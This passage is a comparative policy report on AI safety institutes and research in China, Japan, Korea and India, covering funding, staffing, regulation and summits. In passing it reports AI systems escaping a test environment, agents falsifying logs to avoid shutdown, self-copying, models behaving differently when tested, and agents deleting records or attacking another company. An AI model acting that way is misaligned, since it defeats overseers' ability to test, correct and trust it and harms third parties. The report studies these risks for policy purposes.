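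The grades partly measure openness, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing will do badly. Of the three companies, only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire. Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, which includes benchmark tests of the models, and both beat Meta there. Six of the seven reviewers work in North America or Britain, but the seventh was Zeng Yi, and the failing grades for America's xAI and France's Mistral are evidence against a simple bias towards the West. The index also leaves out Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model bypassed the British safety institute's test environment in August.

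Conversations at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 support the low grades. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance and already find the rules burdensome. Several of their contacts blamed American limits on chip exports for leaving too little computing power for tests. A shortage of chips may well contribute to the low grades, but it can't explain the missing frameworks or whistleblower policies, which don't require chips.

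### Does "safety" mean censorship?

Critics of Chinese AI policy can point to binding rules that focus on content. China's 2021 and 2022 regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes dealt with online content, and the safety reviews required by its 2023 regulation on generative AI are mainly meant to stop politically sensitive answers. Contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Graylin in July 2026 that safety in practice means security and control of information. Even a standards body's guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

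Party documents support the charge less well. In July 2024 the party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. AI-generated content is in a different section. Sheehan concludes that the passage is about large threats to the public, though an official explanation of it mentioned jobs and privacy and left out frontier risks.

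The research itself is the best evidence against the charge that Chinese safety work serves censorship. Chinese scientists have studied whether AI agents falsify logs to avoid shutdown, which would not help a censor. They have also measured how readily agents copy themselves, and their safety benchmark SALAD-Bench includes questions about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference as Graylin, came away convinced that China's safety community now deserves to be taken seriously. Their reports are compatible, because Graylin's evidence on this point came from developers and people close to regulators, while Triolo concentrated on the safety institutes.

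The charge is therefore mostly right about what companies must do but wrong about what researchers study. Under the published rules, a Chinese company risks trouble with the regulator if it releases a chatbot without checking its political answers, but apparently not if it never tests the model for deception. New legislation could narrow the gap between what the rules require and what researchers study. In early 2026, legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and at the China University of Political Science and Law included extreme risks and loss of control in their separate proposals for an AI law, but articles in state media that April argued against passing one.

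## Japan and Korea: safety institutes inside technology agencies

Unlike China, Japan and Korea each have a government safety institute with its own staff. Both institutes opened in 2024 inside existing technology agencies, Japan's in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) and Korea's in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Neither agency is a regulator, and both work to strengthen their country's technology industry. An institute inside such an agency can start quickly and draw on its engineers, but it may also avoid studying risks that industry would prefer to ignore.

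### What came before in Japan

One of Japan's first public arguments about AI ethics began in January 2014, when the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence ran a cover drawing of a female android holding a broom, with a cable in her back. Critics found it sexist, and the society set up an ethics committee that year. Eight of the nine articles in the society's *Ethical Guidelines* (2017) concern the duties of researchers, such as fairness, security and respect for privacy. The ninth applies to AI itself, which must follow the same guidelines if it is to become a member or "quasi-member" of society. This amounts to requiring alignment, but the guidelines offer no method for achieving it.

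Engineers at the state research organisation AIST started from a more practical problem. Buyers can check the code of ordinary software against a specification, but a model that learned to recognise pedestrians from photographs has no line of code for pedestrians to check. AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2020) therefore moves much of the checking to the data. Developers state what the system must achieve in use (avoiding harm, performing well, treating people fairly), list the situations it will meet, and check that their data cover them. A pedestrian detector would need enough pictures of people at night, in the rain and in wheelchairs, and of combinations of these. The method suits reliability failures, but it helps less with a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance the situations it will meet, or with a model that behaves differently when it detects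 that it is being tested.

Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) contributed experience with language models. In 2023 it launched LLM-jp, an open project in which universities and companies build Japanese models together and publish their data and methods. Its members also wrote AnswerCarefully, a set of questions that a Japanese chatbot should refuse or handle with care. Satoshi Sekine, who worked on it, is now a deputy director of J-AISI.

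Japan chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023 and used its May summit in Hiroshima to start talks on common rules for advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. By the end of the year the G7 had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Those who follow it are meant to look for dangers such as help with chemical or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Japanese diplomats had endorsed a text that covers loss of control before Japan had anyone to test for it. In 2025 the process added a reporting framework, under which developers describe how they follow the code.

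Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) on 21 December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024. J-AISI says it was created partly because Britain and the United States had just set up their own institutes, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (Akinai, 2026), a Japanese news report based on J-AISI's notices.

### What came before in Korea

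A scandal drew public attention to chatbot harms in Korea. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users within weeks. Some swapped tips for drawing it into sexual conversations, and others published its hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

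The training data caused as much anger as the chatbot's remarks. Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on billions of private messages from KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app. People had uploaded these conversations to the company's other apps, which analysed their relationships. The privacy terms mentioned developing new services, but Korea's privacy commission ruled that this was not consent to use the messages for a chatbot. In April 2021 it fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000), and in May it published a privacy checklist for AI developers.

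Korean work on offensive language grew in the following years. KOLD (2022), a set of about 40,000 online comments, records whether each comment is offensive and which group it targets. KoSBi (2023), from researchers at Naver and elsewhere, covers bias against 72 social groups. Researchers need Korean datasets because translated English ones miss local targets, such as ethnic Koreans from China. A Korean hate-speech dataset had already appeared earlier in 2020, before the scandal, but the scandal gave researchers a nationally known example of two sociotechnical harms, hate speech and loss of privacy, in a single product.

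The Seoul summit of May 2024 added risks from frontier models to Korea's agenda. Korea and Britain hosted it as a follow-up to the first international AI safety summit. Sixteen companies, including Samsung and Naver, promised at the summit to publish safety frameworks, and President Yoon Suk Yeol promised a Korean safety institute. The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul.

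### Mandate, structure and legal basis

| | J-AISI | Korea AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2024 | November 2024 |
| Host | IPA | ETRI |
| Government lead | Cabinet Office sets policy; the industry ministry and Digital Agency oversee IPA | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Basis | Cabinet strategy of June 2024 | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act |
| Staff | About 30, some part-time (March 2026) | About 30 planned at the opening; six technical evaluators (September 2026) |
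| Main teams | Strategy and planning; evaluation and research; security | Policy and international collaboration; safety framework; safety research |
| Director | Akiko Murakami, part-time | Kim Myuhng-joo |

Both institutes opened before they had the formal basis listed in the table. Japan's cabinet designated J-AISI as the country's central body for AI safety almost four months after the institute began work. Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act a month after Korea AISI opened, and the law took effect in January 2026.

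Article 12 allows the science minister to run a safety institute but does not oblige the minister to do so. The director quotes it in Kim Myuhng-joo (2025), *보다 안전한 AI 생태계와 디지털 시민의식*, a set of slides for a conference. It defines AI safety as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property are safe from risks connected with AI, and in which society has a basis for trusting AI. The institute has six tasks:

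- defining and analysing the risks
- research on safety policy
- research on criteria and methods for evaluation
- research on safety technology and standards
- international exchange and cooperation
- support for making AI systems safe under Article 32

The definition specifies who is harmed but not what causes the harm, so it covers a person injured by a runaway AI system as well as one misled by a faulty medical chatbot. The last task connects the institute to the most powerful models, because Article 32 requires developers to manage risks in systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

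J-AISI has no comparable article. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a human-centred state with four parts: safety and fairness, privacy, security, and transparency. Safety and fairness should reduce "societal risks", including physical, psychological and economic ones. This definition would cover a physical injury from an AI system that nobody can stop, but it doesn't mention loss of control by name, as it does fairness and personal data.

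Japan's AI Act, fully in force since September 2025, is mainly a law for promoting AI. The Cabinet Office's summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, presents the law as necessary because Japan lags in developing and using AI and because many of its people worry about the risks. The plan that followed the law called for technical evaluations of models and for roughly doubling J-AISI's staff immediately.

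On 11 November 2026 a working group in Japan's Cabinet Office discussed a draft that would oblige companies with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures. The government could demand reports, issue orders and penalise companies that disobey, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Under the current law it can only investigate, guide and advise. If the draft becomes law, officials will need someone to judge whether a company's measures are adequate, and J-AISI is an obvious candidate.

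The two institutes are also directed differently. A council led by the Cabinet Office passes government policy to J-AISI, and a steering committee under Murakami reviews its projects. According to J-AISI's July 2026 slides, twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technology bodies take part, including AIST, NII and the police. This brings together many kinds of expertise, but J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and admits that it struggles to act quickly. Its partners have different rules for handling information, its governance has several layers, and limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit AI specialists.

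Korea AISI has a simpler structure but few people to test models. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, a report for the technology site ZDNet Korea, gives figures from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a ruling-party member of parliament. Six of the seven people in the institute's evaluation office run technical tests, and the other works on law and norms. They have five servers with AI chips, two of them rented. Lee's office doubts that this is enough to examine the largest models properly. By the same figures, Japan has 31 people and wants 60 this year and eventually 200. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since Japan's 31 appear to be the whole institute's staff and Korea's six are only its technical evaluators.

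Lee wants parliament to amend the AI Basic Act and give Korea AISI its own budget and the right to appoint its staff, because he thinks an institute inside ETRI cannot recruit freely or evaluate independently.

### What the host agencies contribute

IPA is known in Japan for handling reports of software vulnerabilities and running the national examinations for IT engineers. It therefore has long experience turning technical knowledge into procedures that ordinary companies can follow. J-AISI's publications are mostly of this kind, including a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, an approach to responding to AI incidents and a guide to data quality.

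J-AISI's guide to red-teaming is typical. In 2025 the institute added a worked example, using a system that looks up documents before it answers. The testers first imagine what harm could occur, then how an attacker might cause it, then carry out the attacks and write up the results. The guide includes the documents from each stage, so a company with no AI safety specialists can copy the exercise. This approach would be harder to apply to loss of control, because there is no agreed procedure to write down.

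Japanese researchers publish relatively little on attacks against AI, according to the paper counts, yet one of J-AISI's three main teams works on security. The institute's host agency and the ministries around it therefore probably shape its agenda more than the strengths of Japanese AI research do.

ETRI is a research laboratory that has developed communications technology and got it adopted in international standards. It helped create the digital mobile network that Korea launched in 1996. ETRI supplied Korea AISI's first eight staff, and Korea AISI is structured more like a laboratory than J-AISI is. Korea AISI's *Organization* page lists one section that identifies risks and evaluates models, another that does basic research, and a third that covers policy and cooperation.

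Staff of the two institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants. On the first day, Japanese staff presented their work with companies on healthcare, robots, data and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard), and Korean staff presented policy research and evaluations of models and systems. On the second day, Korean staff introduced the security discussion with a talk on red-teaming models that handle images or sound as well as text.

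The hosts therefore differ in emphasis. J-AISI also has people on the international committee that writes AI standards, and some of them serve as secretaries of the committee's Japanese groups. Korea AISI also tests whether models can help hackers.

### How the directors describe the job

Kim Myuhng-joo, who taught information security at Seoul Women's University, described Korea AISI at its opening as "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". The Asia Business Daily reported that he promised Korean AI companies would meet no obstacles when they went abroad. On the same day, the institute launched a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies. Kim said the consortium would share solutions so that safety rules did not hold companies back.

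Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* page offers companies advice on international evaluations, certification and foreign regulations as a regular service. A Korean company that wants to sell a chatbot in Europe could use this advice to find out which tests its customers or the authorities will expect. The page also describes a national security role for the institute, which includes looking for weaknesses that AI creates in infrastructure.

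In October 2025 Kim said that leading institutes were turning from hypothetical threats posed by foundation models to security risks from malicious use, as Yoo (2025) reports in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* for the regulatory news service MLex. Britain had renamed its institute that February, so Kim was describing a trend outside Korea as much as his own decision. Still, his remark suggests he did not then see loss of control as the institute's most pressing subject.

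A year later Kim was worried about the harm AI can do without a malicious user. His examples in Kim Dong-won's interview (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, are agents that misjudge a task and delete files or spend money. The damage can reach people who never used the AI. Kim wants developers to identify which actions aren't easy to reverse and have a person approve them. Nobody can watch every step of an agent that moves between programs, so he also wants other AI systems to monitor it. He wants records too, so that investigators can trace why the agent acted.

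Researchers who study loss of control propose many of the same safeguards. Kim's case for them rests on the risk from careless agents with too many permissions, so it doesn't require a theory about machines that seek power. This makes the subject easier to raise with companies, much as agent security has done in China. However, the interview deals mainly with agents that make mistakes, which are easier to monitor than agents that try to evade monitoring.

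Kim has not changed his mind about regulation. In the same interview he said that Korea AISI supplies evidence and leaves decisions to companies and the government; it does not license or stop releases. He wants other countries to recognise Korean test results so that companies needn't repeat similar tests in each market. He also admits that companies do not invite the institute to evaluate a model just because it wants to, and he wants to use diplomacy and new rules to get access before release. *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (Park, 2026) reports that the institute signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI in June. In November, however, Kim still named access as a problem to solve.

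J-AISI's director, Murakami, spent more than two decades at IBM Japan, joined the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021, and is now chief data officer of the Sompo group. An insurance executive is a reasonable choice, since her company has to price other people's risks, but her company also uses AI, and she gives the institute only part of her time. J-AISI's status report describes its purpose as addressing risks and encouraging innovation through AI safety. The stated aim for the coming years is to make Japan one of the world's leading countries in developing and using AI, with J-AISI providing the information and technology to make that AI safe.

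### The volunteers

People in Japan who worry mainly about catastrophic risk have built a community outside the institute, with almost no money. Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, listed its groups while making a case for funding them, so he has an interest in presenting them as both capable and neglected. He describes his figures as estimates.

| Group | Estimated size | Main work |
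|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | 35 researchers | Technical research |
| Independent researchers | 25 | Technical and governance research |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Seminars, governance, conferences |
| AI Alignment Network | 6 board members | Panel talks for researchers |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | Public awareness of extinction risk |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | A technical training course |
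| Other groups | 25 part-time volunteers | Student groups, hackathons, translation |

The list adds up to about 100 people, around three times J-AISI's staff, though some may belong to several groups. Together, the people listed do paid work equal to only 2.5 full-time jobs. Members of Shiba AI Lab have presented at ICML and ICLR, so at least part of the research meets international standards.

Meetings began in 2018 and became regular after AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023. Koskinen counts about 80 events in the past year. Japan also hosted a yearly international conference. The London company Conjecture and the Tokyo company Araya organised the first in 2023, and AI Safety Tokyo ran the Technical AI Safety Conference in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the conference moved to Oxford, where a university AI governance programme hosted it with Noeon Research. Koskinen regards the move as evidence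 that the conference was good and that Tokyo could not pay for it.

Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came to Japan, did independent safety research for around six months, found no funding and left the field. Some had already been through selective training programmes abroad. Those who stay have trouble reaching a Japanese audience, because the community is divided between English and Japanese speakers and has few materials in Japanese for politicians who want to learn about the subject.

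Koskinen blames part of this on J-AISI, which received $56 million in a supplementary budget but, he says, gives none of it to groups that work on extinction risk. His contacts there say that staff have too much routine work and little interest in AI safety, and that even small payments require burdensome procedures. He still credits the institute with making Japan a neutral party in international talks, and thinks this could one day help the United States and China cooperate. Koskinen may be biased, since he has tried and failed to get money from the institute, but his complaint about slow procedures is credible because J-AISI makes a similar one about itself.

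Koskinen's list covers only Japan, so it can't be used to compare the number of such volunteers with Korea's. The better-documented Korean efforts to involve people outside government have other aims. On 12 November 2026 the science ministry and Korea AISI launched a group of 80 citizens who report errors and dangers in AI products. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned. A private company, ThinkforBL, trains specialists in AI reliability and runs hackathons with an international network for trustworthy AI. Both efforts are likely to find mistakes in products already in use, but neither seems designed to study dangers from more capable future models, which is what many of the Japanese volunteers want to do.

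### Will institutes that help industry avoid unwelcome risks?

The objection to both institutes is that their hosts and ministries want more AI, so the institutes will choose to study risks where the research helps companies sell it. Koskinen makes this case against J-AISI most directly. He says that IPA and the industry ministry want to attract investment in AI development, which limits what the institute can do, and that many of its leaders are loyal first to the companies that employ them.

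An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has reason to look for problems that developers can fix and to avoid those that might delay a release. If testers find that a Korean chatbot gives wrong drug doses, the developer can correct the model and sell a better product. If they find that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the developer may have no reliable fix, and the safest advice is to delay the release. The sector projects at J-AISI and the certification advice at Korea AISI are both consistent with a preference for fixable problems. J-AISI also lists among its difficulties that users find work on applying AI safety easier to understand than deeper technical work.

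The best evidence against the objection comes from Korea. When the institute opened, The Asia Business Daily's account of current AI risks included loss of control, with self-replication, AI weapons and superintelligence as examples. A year later, Kim's slides followed the international safety report in listing loss of control among the risks from malfunction. An institute that wanted only to reassure industry could have left superintelligence out. But listing a risk takes little effort, and Article 12 doesn't mention loss of control, so the institute would break no rule by ignoring it.

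The Korean institute's six evaluators check whether models can help with cyberattacks, provide dangerous biological information or get around their safeguards. In *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, a newspaper report on a visit to the institute, Jung (2026) writes that it also tests the autonomous behaviour of agents. J-AISI has measured how well models write code for attacks, including models from China and the United States. So the objection is wrong if it means that such institutes study only minor faults. However, most of these tests concern misuse, which companies also want to prevent, and only the work on agents comes close to studying loss of control.

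The gaps could have a more innocent explanation, which is a shortage of staff. Six people with five servers can't test everything, and it makes sense for them to start with dangers that they have methods to test. Britain's institute, like those in Korea and Japan, can't stop a release, but it still studies whether models could escape control. J-AISI's expansion will help show which explanation is right. If its staff doubles and almost nobody works on loss of control, the shortage will no longer be enough to explain the gap.

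Korea AISI already faces a harder test of independence. It has evaluated models from the national programme to build Korean foundation models, and the science ministry that runs the programme is also responsible for the institute. A damaging result would embarrass the ministry as well as the developer, and the institute would then need the ministry's approval for next year's budget. Lee's proposal for a separate budget and control over appointments would remove some of that pressure, though developers could still refuse the institute access to their models.

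## India: responsible AI research and the IndiaAI Safety Institute

India's government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 but had not formally constituted it by October 2026. Most Indian research on AI risk happens in universities, company laboratories and civil-society groups, and it centres on fairness, language, deepfakes and access. These subjects fit a country that builds none of the leading frontier models but whose officials, banks and police use AI on people the systems' designers often didn't have in mind.

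### Why American fairness tests fail in India

Research on algorithmic fairness developed around American law and data, so it mostly tests whether a model treats people differently by race or gender. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues argue that this approach fails in India, where caste, religion and region also matter and much of the data is missing or wrong. The Google Research team interviewed 36 experts, mostly researchers, activists and lawyers, and examined how Indian agencies and companies were using AI.

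One of their examples concerns postcodes. In segregated American cities, a postcode is a good guide to a resident's race, so comparing postcodes can reveal racial bias. In many Indian postcodes, slums stand next to expensive houses. Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of applicants from dominant castes but only 20% of Dalits, the people whom the caste system ranks lowest and who make up 17% of the population. An auditor compares two postcodes, each with this mix of applicants:

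| Applicants | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant castes | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Dalits | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Everyone in the postcode | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Both postcodes have an approval rate of 60%, so the audit finds nothing wrong. In an American city with one postcode that is 90% white and another that is 90% Black, an equally biased model would approve 65% of applicants in the first and 25% in the second, so the same audit would detect the bias. To detect it in India, an auditor needs to know each applicant's caste, but public data by caste are scarce. The model can still infer caste from surnames or occupations.

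The same possession can mean different things in different regions. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks its owner as the richest person in a village. Records can also describe the wrong person. Some women take out loans in the names of male relatives because they expect lending apps to score women lower. Their repayments then go on a man's record, and a model trained on those records may learn that men are better borrowers.

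Local data don't necessarily solve the problem. Apps that rate neighbourhood safety rely on reports from mostly middle-class users, who tend to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe. Police may then patrol those areas more heavily. A face-recognition service for police in eight states retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned and don't look like much of the public.

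Ideas of a fair result also differ in India. A common Western test, "equal opportunity", requires a model to approve the same share of deserving people in every group, for example the same share of borrowers who would repay. Nearly all the interviewees brought up India's constitutional quotas, known as reservations, which set aside places for disadvantaged groups. A model could pass the Western test while approving hardly any Dalits, if past discrimination has left few of them with the records to count as deserving.

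The paper shows how fairness methods can fail but not how often. Sambasivan and colleagues chose interviewees who know most about such harms because they work with marginalised communities, and didn't measure the error rates of any system in use. Their statement that half of Indians had no internet access is also out of date. India now has more than 900 million users, well over half the population, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

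### Language, access and deepfakes

The government's use of AI gives researchers practical reasons to study language and access. Only about 10% of Indians understand English, the language of many AI systems. Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot that answers farmers' questions about income support and other schemes, works in 11 regional languages and handles over 8,000 questions a day. The agriculture ministry told the committee that many AI tools are unavailable in local languages or come from places with different crops and soils. It also said nobody knows who is liable if an AI system recommends the wrong dose of fertiliser.

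Deepfakes are a political priority. The committee asked the IT ministry about media reports that low digital literacy and a fragile media system make Indians more likely to believe false AI output. The ministry pointed to research on detection and to platforms' duties to label AI-generated content and remove deepfakes. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said deepfakes would be a major focus of planned AI rules, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Industry experts quoted that month in Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) cited deepfakes and cyberattacks as reasons for India to write its own safety framework.

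### From principles to an institute

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a national AI strategy in 2018 that focused mainly on uses in farming, health, education, cities and transport. Sambasivan and colleagues criticised it for endorsing fairness and transparency while paying less attention to what is fair in Indian conditions. The seven principles in NITI Aayog's two-part 2021 paper on responsible AI cover safety and reliability, inclusion, equality, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and positive human values, but none mentions loss of control by name.

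The telecommunications department turned one of these ideas into a voluntary fairness standard with three steps: assess the risk of bias, set thresholds for the chosen measures, and test the system against them. A developer could complete all three and still miss the postcode problem if the groups chosen for testing leave out caste.

IIT Madras has a prominent Centre for Responsible AI, whose head, Balaraman Ravindran, chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. In December 2025 the centre and the IndiaAI Mission hosted an official event on safe and trusted AI before the international summit in Delhi, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025). Outside the universities, Digital Futures Lab, a research group in Goa, studies how technology affects societies in the Global South, and the Internet Freedom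 Foundation tracks the spread of face recognition. Such groups can question systems that officials are keen to adopt. Sambasivan and colleagues found that too few people do this.

Interest in a national safety institute grew after India joined the ministerial statement at the 2024 Seoul summit. The Carnegie Endowment took India's decision to join as a sign of political appetite for an institute. *India Takes the Lead* (2025), by IndiaAI, the government division that runs the IndiaAI Mission, reports that Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025, along with the availability of more than 18,000 AI chips for Indian users.

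### A hub and its cells

In its call for partners, IndiaAI gives the institute four tasks:

- research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems for reducing AI risks
- Indian frameworks, guidelines and commitments for AI governance
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing India for "next-generation AI systems"

Only the last clearly points towards more capable future models, and it doesn't specify which dangers to prepare for.

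The institute is meant to work as a hub with partner institutions, which can be universities, companies, start-ups or public agencies. Each partner sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" and does the work the hub assigns. The call for partners opened in May 2025, and IndiaAI extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July.

This design spares the government from recruiting a whole laboratory at civil-service pay, a problem J-AISI has faced. It also lets a team in Chennai study Tamil while another in Jodhpur studies faces. But the hub assigns work partly based on partners' expertise and what they propose in their applications, so it will tend to reproduce the existing strengths of Indian research. If no applicant has a team working on models that deceive their operators, nobody is likely to propose studying such models.

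Official descriptions of the institute's progress don't agree. The call for partners says it "has been established", while the ministry's evidence to the Standing Committee, published in March 2026, says it "is being established". That month a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described it as already working to build safety and trust. In October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said that the mission's "safe and trusted AI" strand had 13 projects in place and that more would follow once the institute was formally constituted (Business Standard, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). The institute's main output by late 2026 was therefore a set of mission-funded research projects on subjects such as reducing bias and detecting deepfakes. Unlike the British institute, it does not appear to have published tests of frontier models.

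Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same event that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". He must be using "AI safety" in a narrow sense that excludes fairness, because Indian researchers have published benchmarks for caste bias. His complaint is more convincing when applied to the institute, since benchmarks come first in its mandate. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times that month, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), treated India as still lacking an institute and warned that without one, others would define AI safety for the developing world.

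### From "safety" to "impact"

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. It was the fourth in a series that Britain began in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. The organisers built the programme around "people, planet and progress". Safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes, alongside others such as skills, social inclusion, science and access to computing power.

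Vaishnaw had told parliament the previous July that the summit would focus on democratising AI to solve real-world problems, as ANI's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February 2026* reports. Official releases from the Government of India (2026) describe a session on how philanthropists and developing countries could make advanced computing affordable. Supporters of this approach think a country needs access to AI before it can have much say over the technology's risks. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, argued at a United Nations meeting in July that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

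Critics had objected to the change of emphasis before the Delhi summit. The 2025 Paris summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title, and afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity. He wanted the next one to prioritise security risks, economic disruption and democratic countries' lead in AI. India's seven themes left room for security risks and economic disruption but gave neither top priority.

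The word "safety" was already missing from the Seoul summit's title, so India continued a trend that richer countries started. Access and safety also compete less than the dispute suggests, because a university without enough chips to run a large model can't study how that model fails. Cheap computing power would help Indian safety researchers too, but only if someone also funds their work.

### A small alignment community

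Some people in India work on alignment and catastrophic risk, mostly through training programmes and volunteer groups with foreign ties. Axiom Futures, an Indian initiative, began a two-month, full-time fellowship in June 2024 for alignment projects with mentors from leading AI safety laboratories. AI Safety India planned a beginners' course, followed by a research fellowship and then help with submitting a paper, and sought funding on Manifund, an American site for funding such projects. Students at IIT Delhi could join an eight-week reading group, described in AI Safety Fundamentals' *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship*. In *SAGA*, Acharya announced a new group in Ahmedabad in 2026.

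Attendance and sign-up figures give a rough idea of the community's size. An informal *AI safety mixer (AI Impact Summit, India)* in Delhi drew 81 people, and 81 signed up for the *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* in Bengaluru. The training organisation BlueDot Impact had 107 sign-ups for its *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*, an online meeting of Indian groups. Some people probably appear in more than one of these figures, and joining a video call takes much less commitment than doing research.

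Most routes into the field lead abroad. Organisers of the Bengaluru hackathon offer the best teams a chance of a fellowship with Apart, an international research group. AI Safety India advertised its course in *Fundamentals of Safe AI Phase 1* on LessWrong, an English-language forum based in the United States, promising to strengthen "talent pipelines originating from India while connecting globally". Axiom Futures has invited people to meet its staff at LISA, a centre for safety researchers in London. Nobody seems to have counted how many Indian researchers emigrate, but India has few employers offering salaried jobs in alignment.

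### Should a developing country put present harms first?

In September 2026, after staff at leading American companies warned of catastrophe, reporters asked whether India would slow its AI work. IT ministry sources replied that India was "not at the frontier end of it" and so had no reason to pause, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They said India had always aimed for applications that work for its people, though they were concerned about safety.

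There is a good case for applying the same reasoning to research. India has few safety researchers, and people there already lose loans or welfare payments because of faulty systems. Laboratories in California and London study whether models deceive their operators, but few will check whether a model penalises a Dalit surname. An Indian researcher may therefore contribute more by testing for such bias than by joining a crowded field abroad.

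The reply is that imported models bring severe risks with them. A model that can help a criminal write malware will do so in India as readily as elsewhere. Business Standard's column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) calls frontier AI a systemic operational and geopolitical risk for India and argues for stronger evaluation and oversight. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026) reports that in December Anthropic announced an Indian laboratory whose first projects could include government portals. If an agent behind such a portal ignored its instructions and deleted records, it would harm Indians even though the model's developer was in San Francisco. The ministry's answer about pausing doesn't address this, because a country with no frontier research to pause can still depend on frontier models.

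The two sides differ partly over what India could do about such models. Only the developer can retrain a proprietary model, so Indian research on how to align one may have little effect. India can still test it, set conditions for public use or refuse to buy it without having a frontier laboratory of its own. Access before release may be hard to get, as Korea AISI has found. Some research would also serve both aims, since a team that checks whether a model's safeguards work in Hindi and Tamil learns about both unequal service and misuse. The argument for focusing on present harms therefore justifies giving them most of India's effort, but not leaving frontier models untested.

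Officials have begun to respond to the frontier risks, mainly through cybersecurity. The ministry sources said that when AI agents act beyond their tasks, this counts as a cyber incident, which organisations must already report, and that the ministry was tightening the reporting rules. This approach suits cases where an agent breaks into another company's computers, but it may miss those where an agent only misleads its own operator. Shrivastava cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a reason for proper regulation. In October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI rules within a month. By 6 December the ministry had delayed it, citing developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

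## Who pays for safety research, and for which topics

India's 13 "safe and trusted AI" projects are a tiny programme, but they are the clearest public example in the four countries of how government funding shapes which topics get studied. The IT ministry has published the first round's themes, winners and budget, along with the rough number of proposals. Chinese funders publish detailed calls, but it is harder to find out who won. For Japan and Korea, even the funding amounts are often unavailable.

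### From a call to a field

IndiaAI started with eight themes: machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data), synthetic data, bias mitigation, ethical frameworks, privacy tools, explainable AI, governance testing and algorithm auditing. According to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects Under Safe and Trusted AI* (2024), universities, start-ups and civil-society groups submitted more than 2,000 proposals, and IndiaAI announced eight winners in October 2024, one per theme. The ministry had largely settled the research topics before anyone applied, and the evaluators chose who would work on them.

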